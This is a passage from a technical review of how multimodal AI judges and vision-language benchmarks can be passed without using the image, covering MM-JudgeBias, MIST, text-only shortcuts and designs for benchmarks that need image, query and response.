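| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.113 → 0.391 | 0.585 → 0.634 | 0.937 → 0.940 |

With reasoning, all four judges reacted more to a black image, though the increase was tiny for Claude Haiku 4.5. Reasoning made little difference with an unrelated image, which the Claude models already handled well. Reasoning also helped them keep their scores unchanged when the extra image was irrelevant to the task. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 seems to have treated an irrelevant image as a problem even when the task didn't need an image. Reasoning may help it identify which inputs the task needs.

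Qwen3-VL-8B is an exception. Its reasoning version had a lower overall score than its version without reasoning (0.655 against 0.738) and a lower Bias-Deviation with a black image (0.177 against 0.336). o3, o4-mini, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 also all ran at high reasoning effort, yet none scored above 0.28 with a black image. Lee and colleagues suggest that differences in how companies train their models matter a good deal. That seems right, but we can't tell from these results which differences matter.

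### When judges may decline to score

Requiring a number is unfair to a judge that can detect when it can't give a sensible one. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the test with three judges, let them answer "N/A" if they couldn't evaluate the response, and excluded items with that answer from the calculation. Overall scores fell only slightly, which they took as support for the original design.

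Leaving out the items a judge declines to score removes the cases in which it detected that something was wrong. GPT-5 mini declined to score 87 percent of the items when both the query and the image were removed. Its low published Bias-Deviation for that change, 0.148, comes from the roughly 26 of 204 items it still scored. Those are probably the items where the missing inputs were hardest to detect, for example because the response repeated the query.

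The last column below counts each refusal as a drop to the lowest score. When the judge gets neither the query nor the image, this gives 0.873 + 0.127 × 0.148 = 0.89.

| Change | GPT-5 mini, number required | Refused when allowed | Deviation on the remaining items | Deviation if refusals count as a full fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | 0.111 | 8.8% | 0.123 | 0.20 |
| No query | 0.222 | 52.0% | 0.189 | 0.61 |
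| No query and a black image | 0.337 | 87.3% | 0.148 | 0.89 |
| Unrelated query | 0.995 | 0% | 0.991 | 0.99 |
| Unrelated image | 0.183 | 4.0% | 0.214 | 0.25 |

Counting refusals this way is generous, because a refusal is not a low score. But GPT-5 mini didn't refuse at random, since it never refused after any of the four harmless changes, or when the query was unrelated and a low score was plainly correct.

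GPT-5 mini often detects that a query is missing, and almost always does when both the query and the image are missing. The original test greatly understated this ability. Its poor results with black and unrelated images hardly change, so they are stronger evidence that it neglects the image.

The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B refused 96 percent of items with neither input and 51 percent with no query. It also refused 45 percent of items with an unrelated image, compared with 4 percent for GPT-5 mini. LLaVA-Critic-7B refused only 20 percent of items with neither input. It may have learned in training to always produce a score.

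The wording of the new prompt could explain part of the gap between queries and images. Its examples of when to answer "N/A" included an unclear or nonsensical instruction or response, but not a missing or unrelated image. A fairer test would have included examples for all three inputs.

A judge could also learn to spot blank images without getting better at checking real ones. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) trained models to decline questions when the image didn't support an answer. The training eliminated made-up answers when the image was blank, but models still sometimes answered from a real image of the right kind that belonged to a different question. They also declined some questions with valid images. The unrelated images in MM-JudgeBias are random, so even Gemini 3 Pro's results don't show that it would notice a mismatched image of the right kind.

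### Changes that may not be harmless

Bias-Conformity is a fair measure only if changing the image leaves the correct verdict unchanged, and some of Lee and colleagues' changes may not. They apply one change of orientation, which can be a mirror image or a half turn, along with seven to nine changes to properties such as colour and sharpness. One of the queries in this group asks for the vertex with the largest x-coordinate, taking the bottom-left dot as the origin. Mirroring the image could change which vertex is the answer. A half turn would also make small print harder to read, and a judge would lose points if it became less confident as a result.

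The added captions have a similar problem. In a published example, the image is a table of singers and their vocal ranges, but the caption describes a bald man eating poached eggs in a café. The mismatch might be a mistake only in the figure. But if the benchmark contains such items, a judge that objected to the caption would be right.

Accurate captions can also mislead judges. One query asked what device a patterned travel bag was made to carry, and the response said a laptop. Claude Haiku 4.5's first judgment was that the bag in the picture looked too big for that. When the researchers kept the same image but added a caption mentioning the bag's "flat, rectangular shape", the judge dropped its earlier reading of the picture and accepted the response, citing the caption as support.

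MM-JudgeBias also tests compositional bias only in single scoring, and the results don't carry over to pairwise comparison. Suppose a black image lowers the scores of two competing responses from 9 and 7 to 5 and 3. The judge has reacted strongly to the missing image but still prefers the same response. Another judge might keep both scores high but switch which response it prefers. Bias-Deviation would rate the first judge better, even though that judge's choice between the responses didn't depend on the image.

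Lee and colleagues also tested how judges react to irrelevant changes in the response, this time using pairwise comparison. They padded 200 responses with redundant sentences and asked five judges to choose between the original and the padded version. Some judges strongly favoured the padded one. Padding swayed the judges more than the order in which the two responses appeared.

### An image the judge is supposed to ignore

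Omar and colleagues tested judges on the Misleading-Image Stress Test (MIST), a set of 200 English sentences. The judge stands in for a human annotator and gives a phrase in each sentence one of four labels, from fully figurative to fully literal, so it has no response to grade. The right label depends only on the sentence.

Thirteen judges labelled every sentence three ways: without an image, with an *aligned* image showing the meaning used in the sentence, and with a *misleading* image showing the other meaning. For "John was ready to hit the sack", an aligned image might show a man going to bed, and a misleading one a man punching a sack. The instructions described the image as background that the judge should not use. If the image was distracting, the judge was to label the sentence as if the image were hidden.

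For comparison, Omar and colleagues also kept the image and deleted the instruction to ignore it, which shows how many labels change when only the prompt changes. The table gives percentages for six of the judges and for all thirteen. The last column covers only the labels that differed between the two images.

| Judge | Labels changed by an aligned image | Labels changed by a misleading image | Labels changed by deleting the instruction | Moves toward the misleading image's meaning |
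|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 7.7 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10.9 | 11.8 | 7.9 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 14.5 | 12.2 | 8.8 | 28 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.9 | 19.2 | 10.6 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.1 | 29.1 | 15.2 | 50 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 42.2 | 39.6 | 29.3 | 52 |
| **All thirteen** | **20.5** | **19.4** | **11.6** | **37** |

For every judge, adding either kind of image changed more labels than the prompt edit did. The difference was small for the judges whose labels changed least. GPT-5.2, for example, changed 10.0 percent of its labels when given an aligned image and 7.7 percent when a paragraph of instructions was removed.

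Inputs with the image also included the paragraph about it, so the extra text could have caused some of the changes. Omar and colleagues found the same pattern in a version that never mentioned the image, which suggests that the text isn't the main cause.

### Disturbed by an image without using it

If a judge were using the pictures, aligned and misleading images would affect its labels differently. Suppose it labels "hit the sack" as figurative when there is no image. It should keep that label when shown the man going to bed, but the man punching a sack should make it more likely to choose literal. Across 200 sentences, misleading images would change more labels than aligned ones, and most of those changes would be toward the meaning in the picture.

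Adding an image changed about a fifth of the judges' labels, with aligned images changing slightly more than misleading ones. When the label differed between the two images, it moved toward the misleading image's meaning only 37 percent of the time. Agreement with the human annotators barely changed: it was 54.4 percent without an image, 53.7 percent with an aligned one and 54.7 percent with a misleading one.

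Omar and colleagues found that swapping one of their two images for the other changed 17.1 percent of labels, nearly as many as adding an image did. The particular image therefore affects the label, though not in a way that follows the image's meaning. These data don't quite support their conclusion that the presence of an image matters and not which of the two it is, because a judge that reacted only to an image's presence would give the same label with either one.

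Omar and colleagues also suggest that most judges actively suppress the picture's meaning. For one of the prompts, they separately counted the labels that changed when a judge received an aligned image. They expect about half of these changes to go toward the picture's meaning if a judge ignores it. The share was lower for 11 of the 13 judges, and for GPT-5.2 it was only 2 changes out of 14. Suppression is possible, since the instructions told the judges to disregard the image, but the scale makes the direction of a change hard to interpret. When Omar and colleagues compared the two images, 71 percent of the movement among the seven judges that came closest to replacing human annotators stayed on the same side of the divide between figurative and literal. A move from "weak figurative" to "fully figurative", for instance, concerns whether an idiom's words have any link to its meaning, and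 neither picture provides evidence about that. Chance may also not be exactly 50 percent, because a label already at the aligned image's end of the scale can only move away from it.

Both images in MIST relate to the phrase, so the test can't measure the effect of a completely unrelated image. Lee and colleagues provide some evidence on this from text-only tasks with three judges. The content of the added image made almost no difference for GPT-5 mini, whose conformity was 0.948 with either an unrelated or a blank image. It mattered a little more for LLaVA-Critic-7B, whose conformity was 0.953 with an unrelated image and 0.971 with a blank one.

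Omar and colleagues switched reasoning off wherever they could in MIST. The judges might change fewer labels with reasoning on, since it made the Claude models in MM-JudgeBias much steadier when an image was irrelevant. MIST has no human baseline for the judges, because each annotator saw only one version of a sentence.

A changed verdict therefore doesn't prove that a judge used an image. Khanbayov and Kurban subtract the changes that follow a harmless edit. The MIST results are a reason to also check that the remaining changes go in the direction the new image supports.

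The same judge can also be swayed by an irrelevant image and largely overlook a necessary one. In MIST, Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed about 30 percent of its labels because of pictures it was told to ignore. In MM-JudgeBias, replacing a necessary image with a black one lowered its scores by only 14 percent of the maximum possible drop, and some of that was probably noise.

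## What agreement with human labels can and cannot show

Researchers usually choose a judge by how often it agrees with human labels, not by how its scores change when it is given a black image. But agreement also depends on which pairs of responses the benchmark contains, so the same judge can look fairly good on one benchmark and barely better than chance on another.

### One judge, two accuracies

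GPT-4o's accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge was 85.3 percent when the more informative response was right and 26.3 percent on the misleading pairs, where it was wrong. Misleading pairs make up 32 percent of the benchmark, so GPT-4o's overall accuracy is

0.68 × 85.3 + 0.32 × 26.3 = 66.4 percent.

If the two kinds were equally common, it would be

0.50 × 85.3 + 0.50 × 26.3 = 55.8 percent.

The judge is the same in both cases. When Zou and colleagues dropped pairs at random to balance the benchmark, the judges' accuracy fell to around 55 percent.

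If *p* is the share of pairs in which the less informative response is right, GPT-4o's accuracy is 85.3 − 59.0*p* percent. The 59.0 is GPT-4o's informativeness bias, so the bias measures how quickly accuracy falls as *p* rises. GPT-4o would do worse than chance if *p* were above about 0.6.

The table applies the same calculation to the other judges, with a simple rule for comparison. All figures are accuracies in percent.

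| Judge | 10% of pairs misleading | 32% (the benchmark) | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.4 | 66.4 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.8 | 66.9 | 59.6 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 76.9 | 65.3 | 55.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 75.7 | 65.3 | 56.9 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 65.7 | 59.2 | 53.9 |
| Always pick the more informative response | 90.0 | 68.0 | 50.0 |

The share of misleading pairs also affects the ranking. GPT-4o scores higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash when fewer than 29 percent of the pairs are misleading, and lower when more are. The two score almost the same on MLLM-as-a-Judge because 32 percent of its pairs are misleading, which is close to that point. The rule beats every judge at 10 and 32 percent, so a judge could improve its score on this benchmark by relying less on the image.

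### Which mix resembles real use

Zou and colleagues argue that the balanced mix better reflects how well judges perform. It is a good diagnostic, because a judge gains nothing by preferring informative responses when that preference is wrong half the time. But they don't show that half the pairs in ordinary use are misleading. The 32 percent comes from answers that six models actually wrote, so it is probably closer to ordinary use, at least for models of that generation.

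The share will also vary with the task. It may be low when both models describe images accurately and one says more, and high when someone uses the judge to catch invented details. So neither 66 nor 56 percent is GPT-4o's accuracy in general. To predict its accuracy in a particular use, we would need its accuracy on each kind of pair and the share of each kind in that use. The prediction could still be wrong, because the errors in new responses may be harder or easier to spot.

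### High accuracy without looking

Suppose a benchmark has 100 charts. For each chart, one response gives a bar's value as 40 and the other gives it as 60, and the lower figure is right for 90 of the charts. Judge A, which always picks the lower figure and never looks at the chart, scores 90 percent. So does Judge B, which reads every chart but misreads ten.

Suppose someone redraws every chart so that the other response becomes true. Judge A's accuracy falls to 10 percent, while Judge B, if it reads the new charts equally well, still scores 90. The original accuracy did not show this difference. If the lower figure had been right for 70 or all 100 of the charts, Judge A would have scored 70 or 100 percent. So for any accuracy, there can be a judge whose verdict never depends on the image. A judge can also depend entirely on the image and score zero, if it reads every chart correctly but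 always picks the false response.

Accuracy does prove that a judge uses the image if it is higher than any judge could achieve from the text alone. That ceiling is

best accuracy without the image = average of max(P(first response is right | text), P(second response is right | text)),

where "text" means the query and both responses. In the chart example the ceiling is 90 percent. It falls to 50 percent if each text appears equally often with an image that makes the first response right and one that makes the second right. On most benchmarks we don't know the ceiling. Testing a judge without images gives only a lower estimate, because a better text-only judge might find more clues.

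The same problem arises in training. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* proves that, for models that answer questions, the lowest possible training loss without the image exceeds the lowest possible loss with it by exactly

I(A; V | Q),

where A is the answer, V the image and Q the question. This quantity, the conditional mutual information, measures how much the image reveals about the answer to someone who already knows the question. If it is close to zero, a model that ignores the image can have almost the lowest possible loss, so the loss gives little reason to look.

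Adding the image raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points, depending on which of the paper's ten domains was tested. For 46.1 percent of the questions, at least one of five models still answered correctly without the image, though some of those answers must have been lucky guesses.

### Questions answerable without the picture

Researchers ran into this problem in visual question answering long before they used multimodal models as judges. *Multi-Modal Data Spectrum* (Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues, 2026) describes the history as a "cat-and-mouse game". In the original 2015 VQA dataset, a model could do well by guessing the most common answer to each type of question.

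In 2017, Goyal and colleagues introduced VQAv2, which pairs each question with two images that lead to different answers. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer both times, so it can't get both right. In 2018, Agrawal and colleagues introduced VQA-CP, in which the usual answers differ between the training and test data. For example, most bananas might be yellow in the training data and green in the test data, so a model that had only learned to answer "yellow" would do badly.

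The later test sets VQA-CE and VQA-VS targeted subtler shortcuts that combine cues from the question and the image. MMMU, a set of college-level questions, also included some that text-only models could solve, and its successor, MMMU-Pro, filters these out.

### Closing one shortcut and opening another

Madaan and colleagues examined 23 benchmarks to see whether such efforts had worked. They replaced the image, the question, or both with those from another test item, and left the answer options unchanged. Three sizes of Cambrian-1, an open model, answered each version, and the researchers took the majority vote. The table gives accuracy in percent for four of the benchmarks.

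| Benchmark | Everything correct | Wrong image | Wrong question | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE (is an object present?) | 90 | 56 | 50 | 50 |
| AI2D (science diagrams) | 77 | 61 | 30 | 26 |
| MMMU (college subjects) | 45 | 38 | 31 | 27 |
| MMBench, Chinese version (general) | 80 | 34 | 70 | 28 |

POPE works as intended, since accuracy falls to roughly chance when either the image or the question is wrong. For the same image, the correct answer is yes to some questions and no to others, so models can't rely on the image or the question alone. AI2D has a text-only shortcut, while on MMBench the models lost only 10 points when given the wrong question.

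Only four of the 23 benchmarks needed both inputs overall, and even in one of those, models could answer some questions without the right image. On questions about relative location in a set built from COCO photographs, they scored 54 percent with the wrong image and 32 percent with both inputs wrong. Several benchmarks designed to prevent text-only answers, including MMMU-Pro and MM-Star, allowed image-only answers.

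A model can answer from the image and options alone because the options often reveal the question. In one example, the picture shows two creatures and the options are competitive, parasitic, symbiotic and predatory. The model still chose "symbiotic" when the question asked where a giraffe was. This shows that the benchmark can't be used to distinguish a model that reads the question from one that doesn't. It doesn't prove that the model would ignore a sensible question, because guessing the intended question is reasonable when the one given makes no sense. GPT-5 even described one such question as "a distraction".

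Benchmarks for judges can have the same gap. If the worse response in every pair contains a false statement about the image, a judge can pick the better one without using the query. That judge might not reject a response that describes the image accurately but answers a different question.

A larger model may score higher without making better use of the image. On MMMU, accuracy rose from 42 percent for the smallest version of Cambrian-1 to 49 percent for the largest. With the wrong image, it also rose by 7 points, from 35 to 42 percent. The whole improvement could have come from better guessing from the text, and we couldn't tell this from the normal score alone.

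### Sorting the questions one by one

A benchmark's average hides which of its questions have shortcuts. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, therefore had 14 models answer each question four times: with everything, with the image and options, with the question and options, and with the options alone. Their method estimates the chance of a correct answer in each case, for a model of average ability, and uses these estimates to score four explanations:

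- **Both inputs are needed:** P(everything) − max(P(image), P(question))
- **The image is enough:** P(image) − max(P(question), P(options))
- **The question is enough:** P(question) − max(P(image), P(options))
- **Either is enough:** min(P(image), P(question)) − P(options)

Each item is classified by its highest score. Suppose models answer an item correctly 30 percent of the time from the options alone, 35 percent with the image added, 85 percent with the question added instead, and 90 percent with everything. The respective scores are 5, −50, 50 and 5 points, so the item is classified as one where the question is enough without the image. Without the options-only test, the 35 percent might look like evidence that models used the image, although they can get most of it from the options.

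The full method also uses a separate estimate of how the evidence is divided between the image and the question. To test it, Zhang and colleagues had people answer 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks with either the image or the question hidden. An input counted as enough if at least three of five people answered correctly with it alone. The method's label matched the human label for 61.3 percent of questions, compared with 55.8 percent for the best earlier method and 25.0 percent for random labels.

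This makes the method useful for estimating what a benchmark contains, but risky for deciding whether to delete a particular question, since it gets nearly two in five wrong. Its results also depend on the 14 models. If the models are bad at reading a certain kind of diagram, the method may misjudge what the image contributes.

The human labels are also an imperfect standard, because they depend on what people know. One question asks for the capital of Wyoming and includes a map. Most annotators could answer it from the text alone, but if the capital were more obscure, they might not have been able to, even though a model could. So a question that seems to people to need both inputs may still have a text-only shortcut for a model.

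### Answers about images that were never there

*MIRAGE* tested four models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro) on questions from six benchmarks with the images removed, without telling the models that anything was missing. On average, they kept 70 to 80 percent of the accuracy they had with the images.

That figure includes lucky guesses. On MMMU-Pro, for example, GPT-5.1 scored 76.0 percent with images and 47.9 percent without them, so it kept 63 percent of its accuracy. If we subtract from each score the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, the share it kept falls to 45 percent. That is still a lot for a benchmark whose designers had already tried to remove questions that didn't need the image.

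Models gave confident visual details more than 60 percent of the time, on average, on 200 questions written to test whether they describe missing images. With extra instructions of the kind common in evaluations, most models did so 90 to 100 percent of the time.

GPT-5.1 generally did worse when it was told that the image was missing and that it should guess. Benchmark designers often look for shortcuts by asking a model to guess, so they may miss questions that the same model would answer correctly if it behaved as though it had the image.

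The most extreme result comes from a real version of Judge A. The researchers trained a small text-only model on questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it beat every frontier model they tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. The model could not process images, so its accuracy can't be evidence of visual skill.

The researchers also removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. This cut three benchmarks to about a quarter of their size and changed the models' ranking on two of them. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5 to 15.4 percent.

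Much of that fall probably comes from the way the researchers selected the questions. MicroVQA has five options per question, so if three models guessed independently, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49 percent, of the questions. Many good questions would therefore be removed by chance. GPT-5.1 got all the remaining questions wrong without the image, so it would score zero if it gave the same answers again, compared with 20 percent for random guessing. The cleaned benchmark is harder to pass by guessing from the text, but a low score on it doesn't mean that the original score was almost entirely text-based. The researchers don't claim that models never use images.

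These findings matter for judges because judge benchmarks reuse many of the same questions. A judge that can work out the answer from the question alone can pick the response that gives it. For example, the reasoning part of Multimodal RewardBench 2 draws on BLINK, where Madaan and colleagues found text-only shortcuts. It also draws on V* Bench, one of the four benchmarks that needed both inputs overall.

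### When text is fair evidence

A judge that relies on text isn't always taking a shortcut. A response that contradicts itself or answers only half the question is flawed whatever the image shows. Most of the usual judging criteria don't require the image, and human annotators apply them too. If both responses describe the image accurately, the more complete one is usually better. A judge that picks it without checking the image gets the right verdict for a reason people would accept.

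On this argument, people preferred the more informative response in 68 percent of pairs because they value informativeness, and a good judge should learn that preference. The pattern would therefore not be a flaw in the benchmark, and high accuracy without the image would partly reflect the judge's ability to assess quality.

This is a good reason to use the text, but it doesn't justify relying on the text alone. A judge could start by favouring the more informative response and switch to the other when the image contradicts it. GPT-4o's 26.3 percent accuracy on the misleading pairs suggests that it switches far too rarely.

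Human preferences can also be wrong in the same direction as the judge's. In one pair from VL-RewardBench, the query is which way to push a red car to bring it closer to an American flag. Both responses give the answer as left, but the longer one first places the flag to the right of the car. Annotators preferred the longer response, even though it contradicts itself. Zou and colleagues count this as a labelling error, but on the original benchmark, a judge that preferred the shorter response because of the contradiction would have been marked wrong.

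The informativeness bias metric can't measure whether people also tend to trust a detailed answer without checking it, because it treats the human labels as correct and so gives people a bias of zero by definition. If annotators do have this tendency, a judge can agree with them partly because it has the same one.

### The gap between judges and people

Multimodal RewardBench 2 tries to use only pairs on which people clearly agree. It has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks: generating images from text, editing images, producing documents that mix text and images, and reasoning about images. Hu and colleagues report these accuracies, in percent:

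| Judge | Text to image | Editing | Mixed text and images | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 79.5 | 76.3 |
| GPT-5 | 70.5 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 70.2 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | 71.3 | 75.1 | 66.6 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1 | 67.3 | 70.5 | 56.6 | 64.6 |
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | 65.0 | 61.5 | 51.9 | 59.7 |

On the three generation tasks, people agreed with one another 95.6 percent of the time, about 20 percentage points more often than Gemini 3 Pro agreed with them.

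The way Hu and colleagues selected the pairs makes this gap larger. They first removed pairs on which nine AI judges almost all agreed, which took out many pairs that are easy for judges. They then removed pairs on which the human ratings were far apart, close to the middle of the scale, or tied, which raised agreement between people. The gap on the remaining pairs is real, but it would probably be smaller on a random sample.

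Newer scores show little progress on text-to-image pairs. Wizwand's *Human Preference Agreement on MM-RewardBench2 T2I*, a leaderboard with results from May 2026, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 75.1 percent, 0.7 points above Gemini 3 Pro. With 1,000 pairs, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. An additional method called ARR raised Gemini 3.1 Pro to 78.9 percent and GPT-5 from 70.5 to 74.7 percent.

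Agreement also depends on the mix of pairs. Some pairs in the reasoning task compare a text-only response with one that also contains images. GPT-5 agreed with people on 88.2 percent of these pairs when people preferred the response with images, but on 38.9 percent when they preferred the text-only one. Gemini 3 Pro also favoured responses with images, but its gap was 17.9 points, compared with 49.3 for GPT-5. A benchmark in which the better response usually contained images would raise both judges' agreement, especially GPT-5's.

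Judges also agreed with people more often when the two responses came from different models. In image generation, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with them on 79.7 percent of those pairs, and on 70.4 percent when both images came from one model. Someone who uses a judge to choose among outputs from a single model should therefore expect lower accuracy than the overall score.

### Does agreement predict usefulness?

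A benchmark score may still be useful if it predicts how well a judge works in practice, whatever the reason for the judge's verdicts. Hu and colleagues tested this by having seven judges pick the best of eight responses. Judges with higher scores on Multimodal RewardBench 2 generally made better choices, with correlations above 0.8 on all four tasks. When GPT-5 chose among GPT-4o's answers to EMMA, a benchmark of visual reasoning, accuracy rose from 32 to 45 percent.

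This is the best evidence that agreement with people measures something worthwhile. But in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that judges with similar agreement scores can still perform differently. They built small reward models by adding a simple scoring component to Qwen3-VL and training it to prefer real captions to altered ones. Two versions, trained on different halves of the altered captions, had similar benchmark accuracy but differed by 6.4 points in judging hallucinations. Benchmark rank also didn't predict which of their reward models would be better at choosing among several responses.

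The two findings are compatible. Hu and colleagues compared judges of very different overall ability, and a much stronger model is likely to be better both at agreeing with people and at choosing responses. Li, Fan and colleagues compared reward models that differed mainly in what their training pairs had trained them to detect. They also retrained one of these models on examples of a captioning model's mistakes. Using the retrained model to choose among the captioning model's captions reduced invented objects by 5.1 points on CHAIR, a standard measure. Yet it scored lower than the original on every reward benchmark, so anyone choosing by benchmark accuracy would have kept the original.

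## How to build a benchmark that needs image, query and response

A benchmark needs all three inputs if any one or two of them never help to predict the correct verdict, while all three together always settle it. For single scoring with equal numbers of right and wrong responses, this means

P(response is correct | any two inputs) = 1/2

P(response is correct | all three inputs) = 0 or 1

### Eight items about two vehicles

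In an invented example, image 1 shows a red vehicle on the left and a blue one on the right, and image 2 shows them swapped. One query asks for the colour of the left vehicle, and the other asks for the colour of the right one. The response is either "red" or "blue".

| Image | Query | Response | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (red left, blue right) | Left? | Red | Accept |
| 1 | Left? | Blue | Reject |
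| 1 | Right? | Red | Reject |
| 1 | Right? | Blue | Accept |
| 2 (blue left, red right) | Left? | Red | Reject |
| 2 | Left? | Blue | Accept |
| 2 | Right? | Red | Accept |
| 2 | Right? | Blue | Reject |

Four of the eight responses are correct. A judge that can't see the image can't distinguish the first row from the fifth. The response "red" is right in one and wrong in the other, so a judge that gives both the same verdict gets exactly one right. Without the query, it can't distinguish the first row from the third. Without the response, it can work out that the answer to the first item should be red, but not whether the response is "red". Hiding any one or two of the inputs therefore leaves the judge at 50 percent accuracy.

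A judge that accepts everything also scores 50 percent, but stricter scoring makes such judges easier to spot. *NaturalBench* (2024), a test for models that answer questions, uses pairs of images and pairs of questions. One of its measures gives a point only if the model answers a question correctly for both images, so a judge that ignored the image would give the same verdict both times and score zero. Models always did worse on this measure than on a similar one that required correct answers to both questions about one image, so they handled a new image less well than a new question.

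Researchers can assemble such sets from existing questions. *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs* (2026) combines two images with two questions so that the answer to each question is "yes" for one image and "no" for the other. Giving each of the four combinations a "yes" response and a "no" response would produce eight judging items with the same structure as the vehicle example. Someone would still have to check the items, because a question about one image can have the same answer for another.

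### When the response repeats the query

Real responses are usually sentences, and a response such as "the vehicle on the left is red" reveals the query. A judge could check it against the image without reading the query.

Pairwise comparison doesn't solve this. If both sentences are about the vehicle on the left, the judge can choose between them without the query. If both are true but only one is about that vehicle, the judge can choose without the image.

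One solution is to show all four possible sentences every time (left red, left blue, right red and right blue) and ask for the best response. A judge without the image can narrow the choice to the two sentences that address the query, while a judge without the query can narrow it to the two that are true. Either judge then has to guess and is right half the time, so only a judge with both the image and the query can always choose correctly.

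### Writing queries that need the image

Lee and colleagues took the images for MM-JudgeBias from 29 existing benchmarks but wrote new queries, because judges can often assess answers to the original queries without using every input. They instructed Gemini 2.5 Pro to write three queries for each image that could be answered only by using both the image and the text. The hardest type had to combine several visual details and take at least two steps of reasoning. Gemini then ranked the three.

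Twelve people chose the best query, with Gemini's ranking in front of them, and rejected it unless it met all four of these conditions:

- It doesn't conflict with the image.
- Nobody could answer it without the image.
- It fits the intended subject area.
- It has an answer.

GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote the responses. The finished benchmark has 1,804 items, 922 of them in the hardest category. About 200 are text-only tasks, which Lee and colleagues wrote separately to test whether an irrelevant image sways the judge.

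This process produces realistic responses because models wrote them and nobody inserted errors. But the second condition applies only to the query, not the verdict. Adding up two numbers in a table requires the table, but a judge can reject a response for an addition error without seeing the table. Seeing Gemini's ranking may also have influenced the annotators' choices.

MM-JudgeBias also has no correct verdicts to check the judges against. Its measures compare a judge's score before and after a change, so they can't show whether the first score was right. All three models that wrote responses were also among the judges, and Lee and colleagues found that judges tend to favour their own responses.

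### False claims that read like true ones

A benchmark with correct verdicts needs some responses known to be wrong. The easiest way to get them is to insert errors into good responses, but this often leaves traces in the text. *SugarCrepe* (2023) examined benchmarks in which a model has to pick the true caption for an image, and found that the false captions were often nonsensical or ungrammatical. Two text-only models, one trained to judge common sense and the other grammar, matched or beat the best image models on 9 of 10 tasks.

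Language models now write much more fluent errors, but these can still have a recognisable style. *Enhancing Vision-Language Compositional Understanding with Multimodal Synthetic Data* (2025) therefore uses the same model to write both a false caption and a new true one, so that any traces of the model's style should appear in both. Comparing an untouched answer with an edited one lacks this control, which may be why a judge in FOCUS so often preferred the original even when the edit was harmless.

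*Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (2026) makes false captions by replacing one element of a true caption with another of the same type, such as one object with another. It compares the perplexity of the true and false captions, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Similar perplexity rules out obvious awkwardness, but subtler patterns could remain. For example, if the false captions mentioned chairs more often than the true ones, the average perplexity might not show it.

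Park and colleagues also checked their edits by comparing the answer in each altered response with the known correct answer, and discarded responses in which the intended detail hadn't changed. This keeps correct responses from being labelled as wrong, but it doesn't test whether the wording alone reveals the error.

The safest option is to pair the same sentence with two images, one that makes it true and one that makes it false. If "the bar stands at 60" appears once with a chart where it is true and once with a chart where it is false, a judge can't tell from the wording which case it is looking at.

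### Editing images and checking the edits

Khanbayov and Kurban made the second image by editing the first, which can be hard. For ChartQA, they could work from the tables behind the charts. MathVista had no such data, so their program had to find the bars in the image and read their labels. According to their records, 62 of the 1,000 MathVista questions were of a suitable type. The program detected the bars in 24 of these, identified the named bars in 17, and reproduced the stated answer in 16, so they kept only those 16.

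Photographs were harder still. GQA is a set of questions about photographs with labelled objects, and the researchers tried to change the colour of one object in each. They had decided in advance to use a dataset only if at least 95 percent of its edits were valid. Seven rounds of fixes raised the rate from 55 to 70 percent, so they dropped GQA. In a human review of 100 edits, 30 failed:

- In 16, people couldn't see the change.
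- In 7, the scene contained another, unlabelled object that looked like the target.
- In 7, the edited object wasn't recognisable as the one named in the text.

Dropping GQA was the right decision. So many of its edits failed that even a perfect judge might score only about 0.70 on grounding, the same as Gemini 3.5 Flash's average on the remaining datasets.

In the other checks, reviewers accepted all 50 edits from ChartQA and all 50 from HallusionBench, but the true failure rate in each could still be almost 6 percent (at 95 percent confidence). To show at the same confidence level that at least 95 percent of edits are valid, reviewers would need to accept 59 out of 59.

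A judge may use the image and still fail to detect an edit, so an unchanged verdict doesn't show that the judge ignored the image, even if human reviewers have confirmed that the edit is valid.

### How the answer leaked on ScienceQA

Khanbayov and Kurban started with 50 of the ScienceQA questions about the capital of a highlighted state. Their program couldn't find the highlighted area for Delaware or Rhode Island, the two smallest states, which left 48 questions. They created false answers by replacing the correct capital with that of another state. They could then make a false answer true by highlighting that other state on the map instead.

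Judges that couldn't see the map caught nearly every false answer. One answer said the highlighted state was Wyoming and its capital was Denver, which anyone who knows the state capitals can reject. The researchers removed the state's name from the answers, but this didn't help because the question also named the state. After they removed the name from the question too, the judges still caught nearly every false answer.

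The remaining clue was in the answer options. Each question came with four possible capitals, and the false capital was one of them in only 2 of the 48 items. In the other 46, a judge could reject the false capital because it wasn't among the choices. Khanbayov and Kurban therefore kept only the items where they could use one of the question's own wrong options as the false capital, which left 22.

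Judges without the map then detected between 36 and 64 percent of the errors. That seems close to chance, but with 22 items, the margin of error around 50 percent is about 21 points either way, so a fairly strong clue could still remain. About 100 items would reduce the margin to 10 points.

People reading these items might never have noticed the problem with the options, because the false answers looked reasonable. The researchers found it during the main audit, and only because the judges did far too well without the image. A test without images first would have shown the problem before they ran any other judge.

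### Baselines with each input hidden

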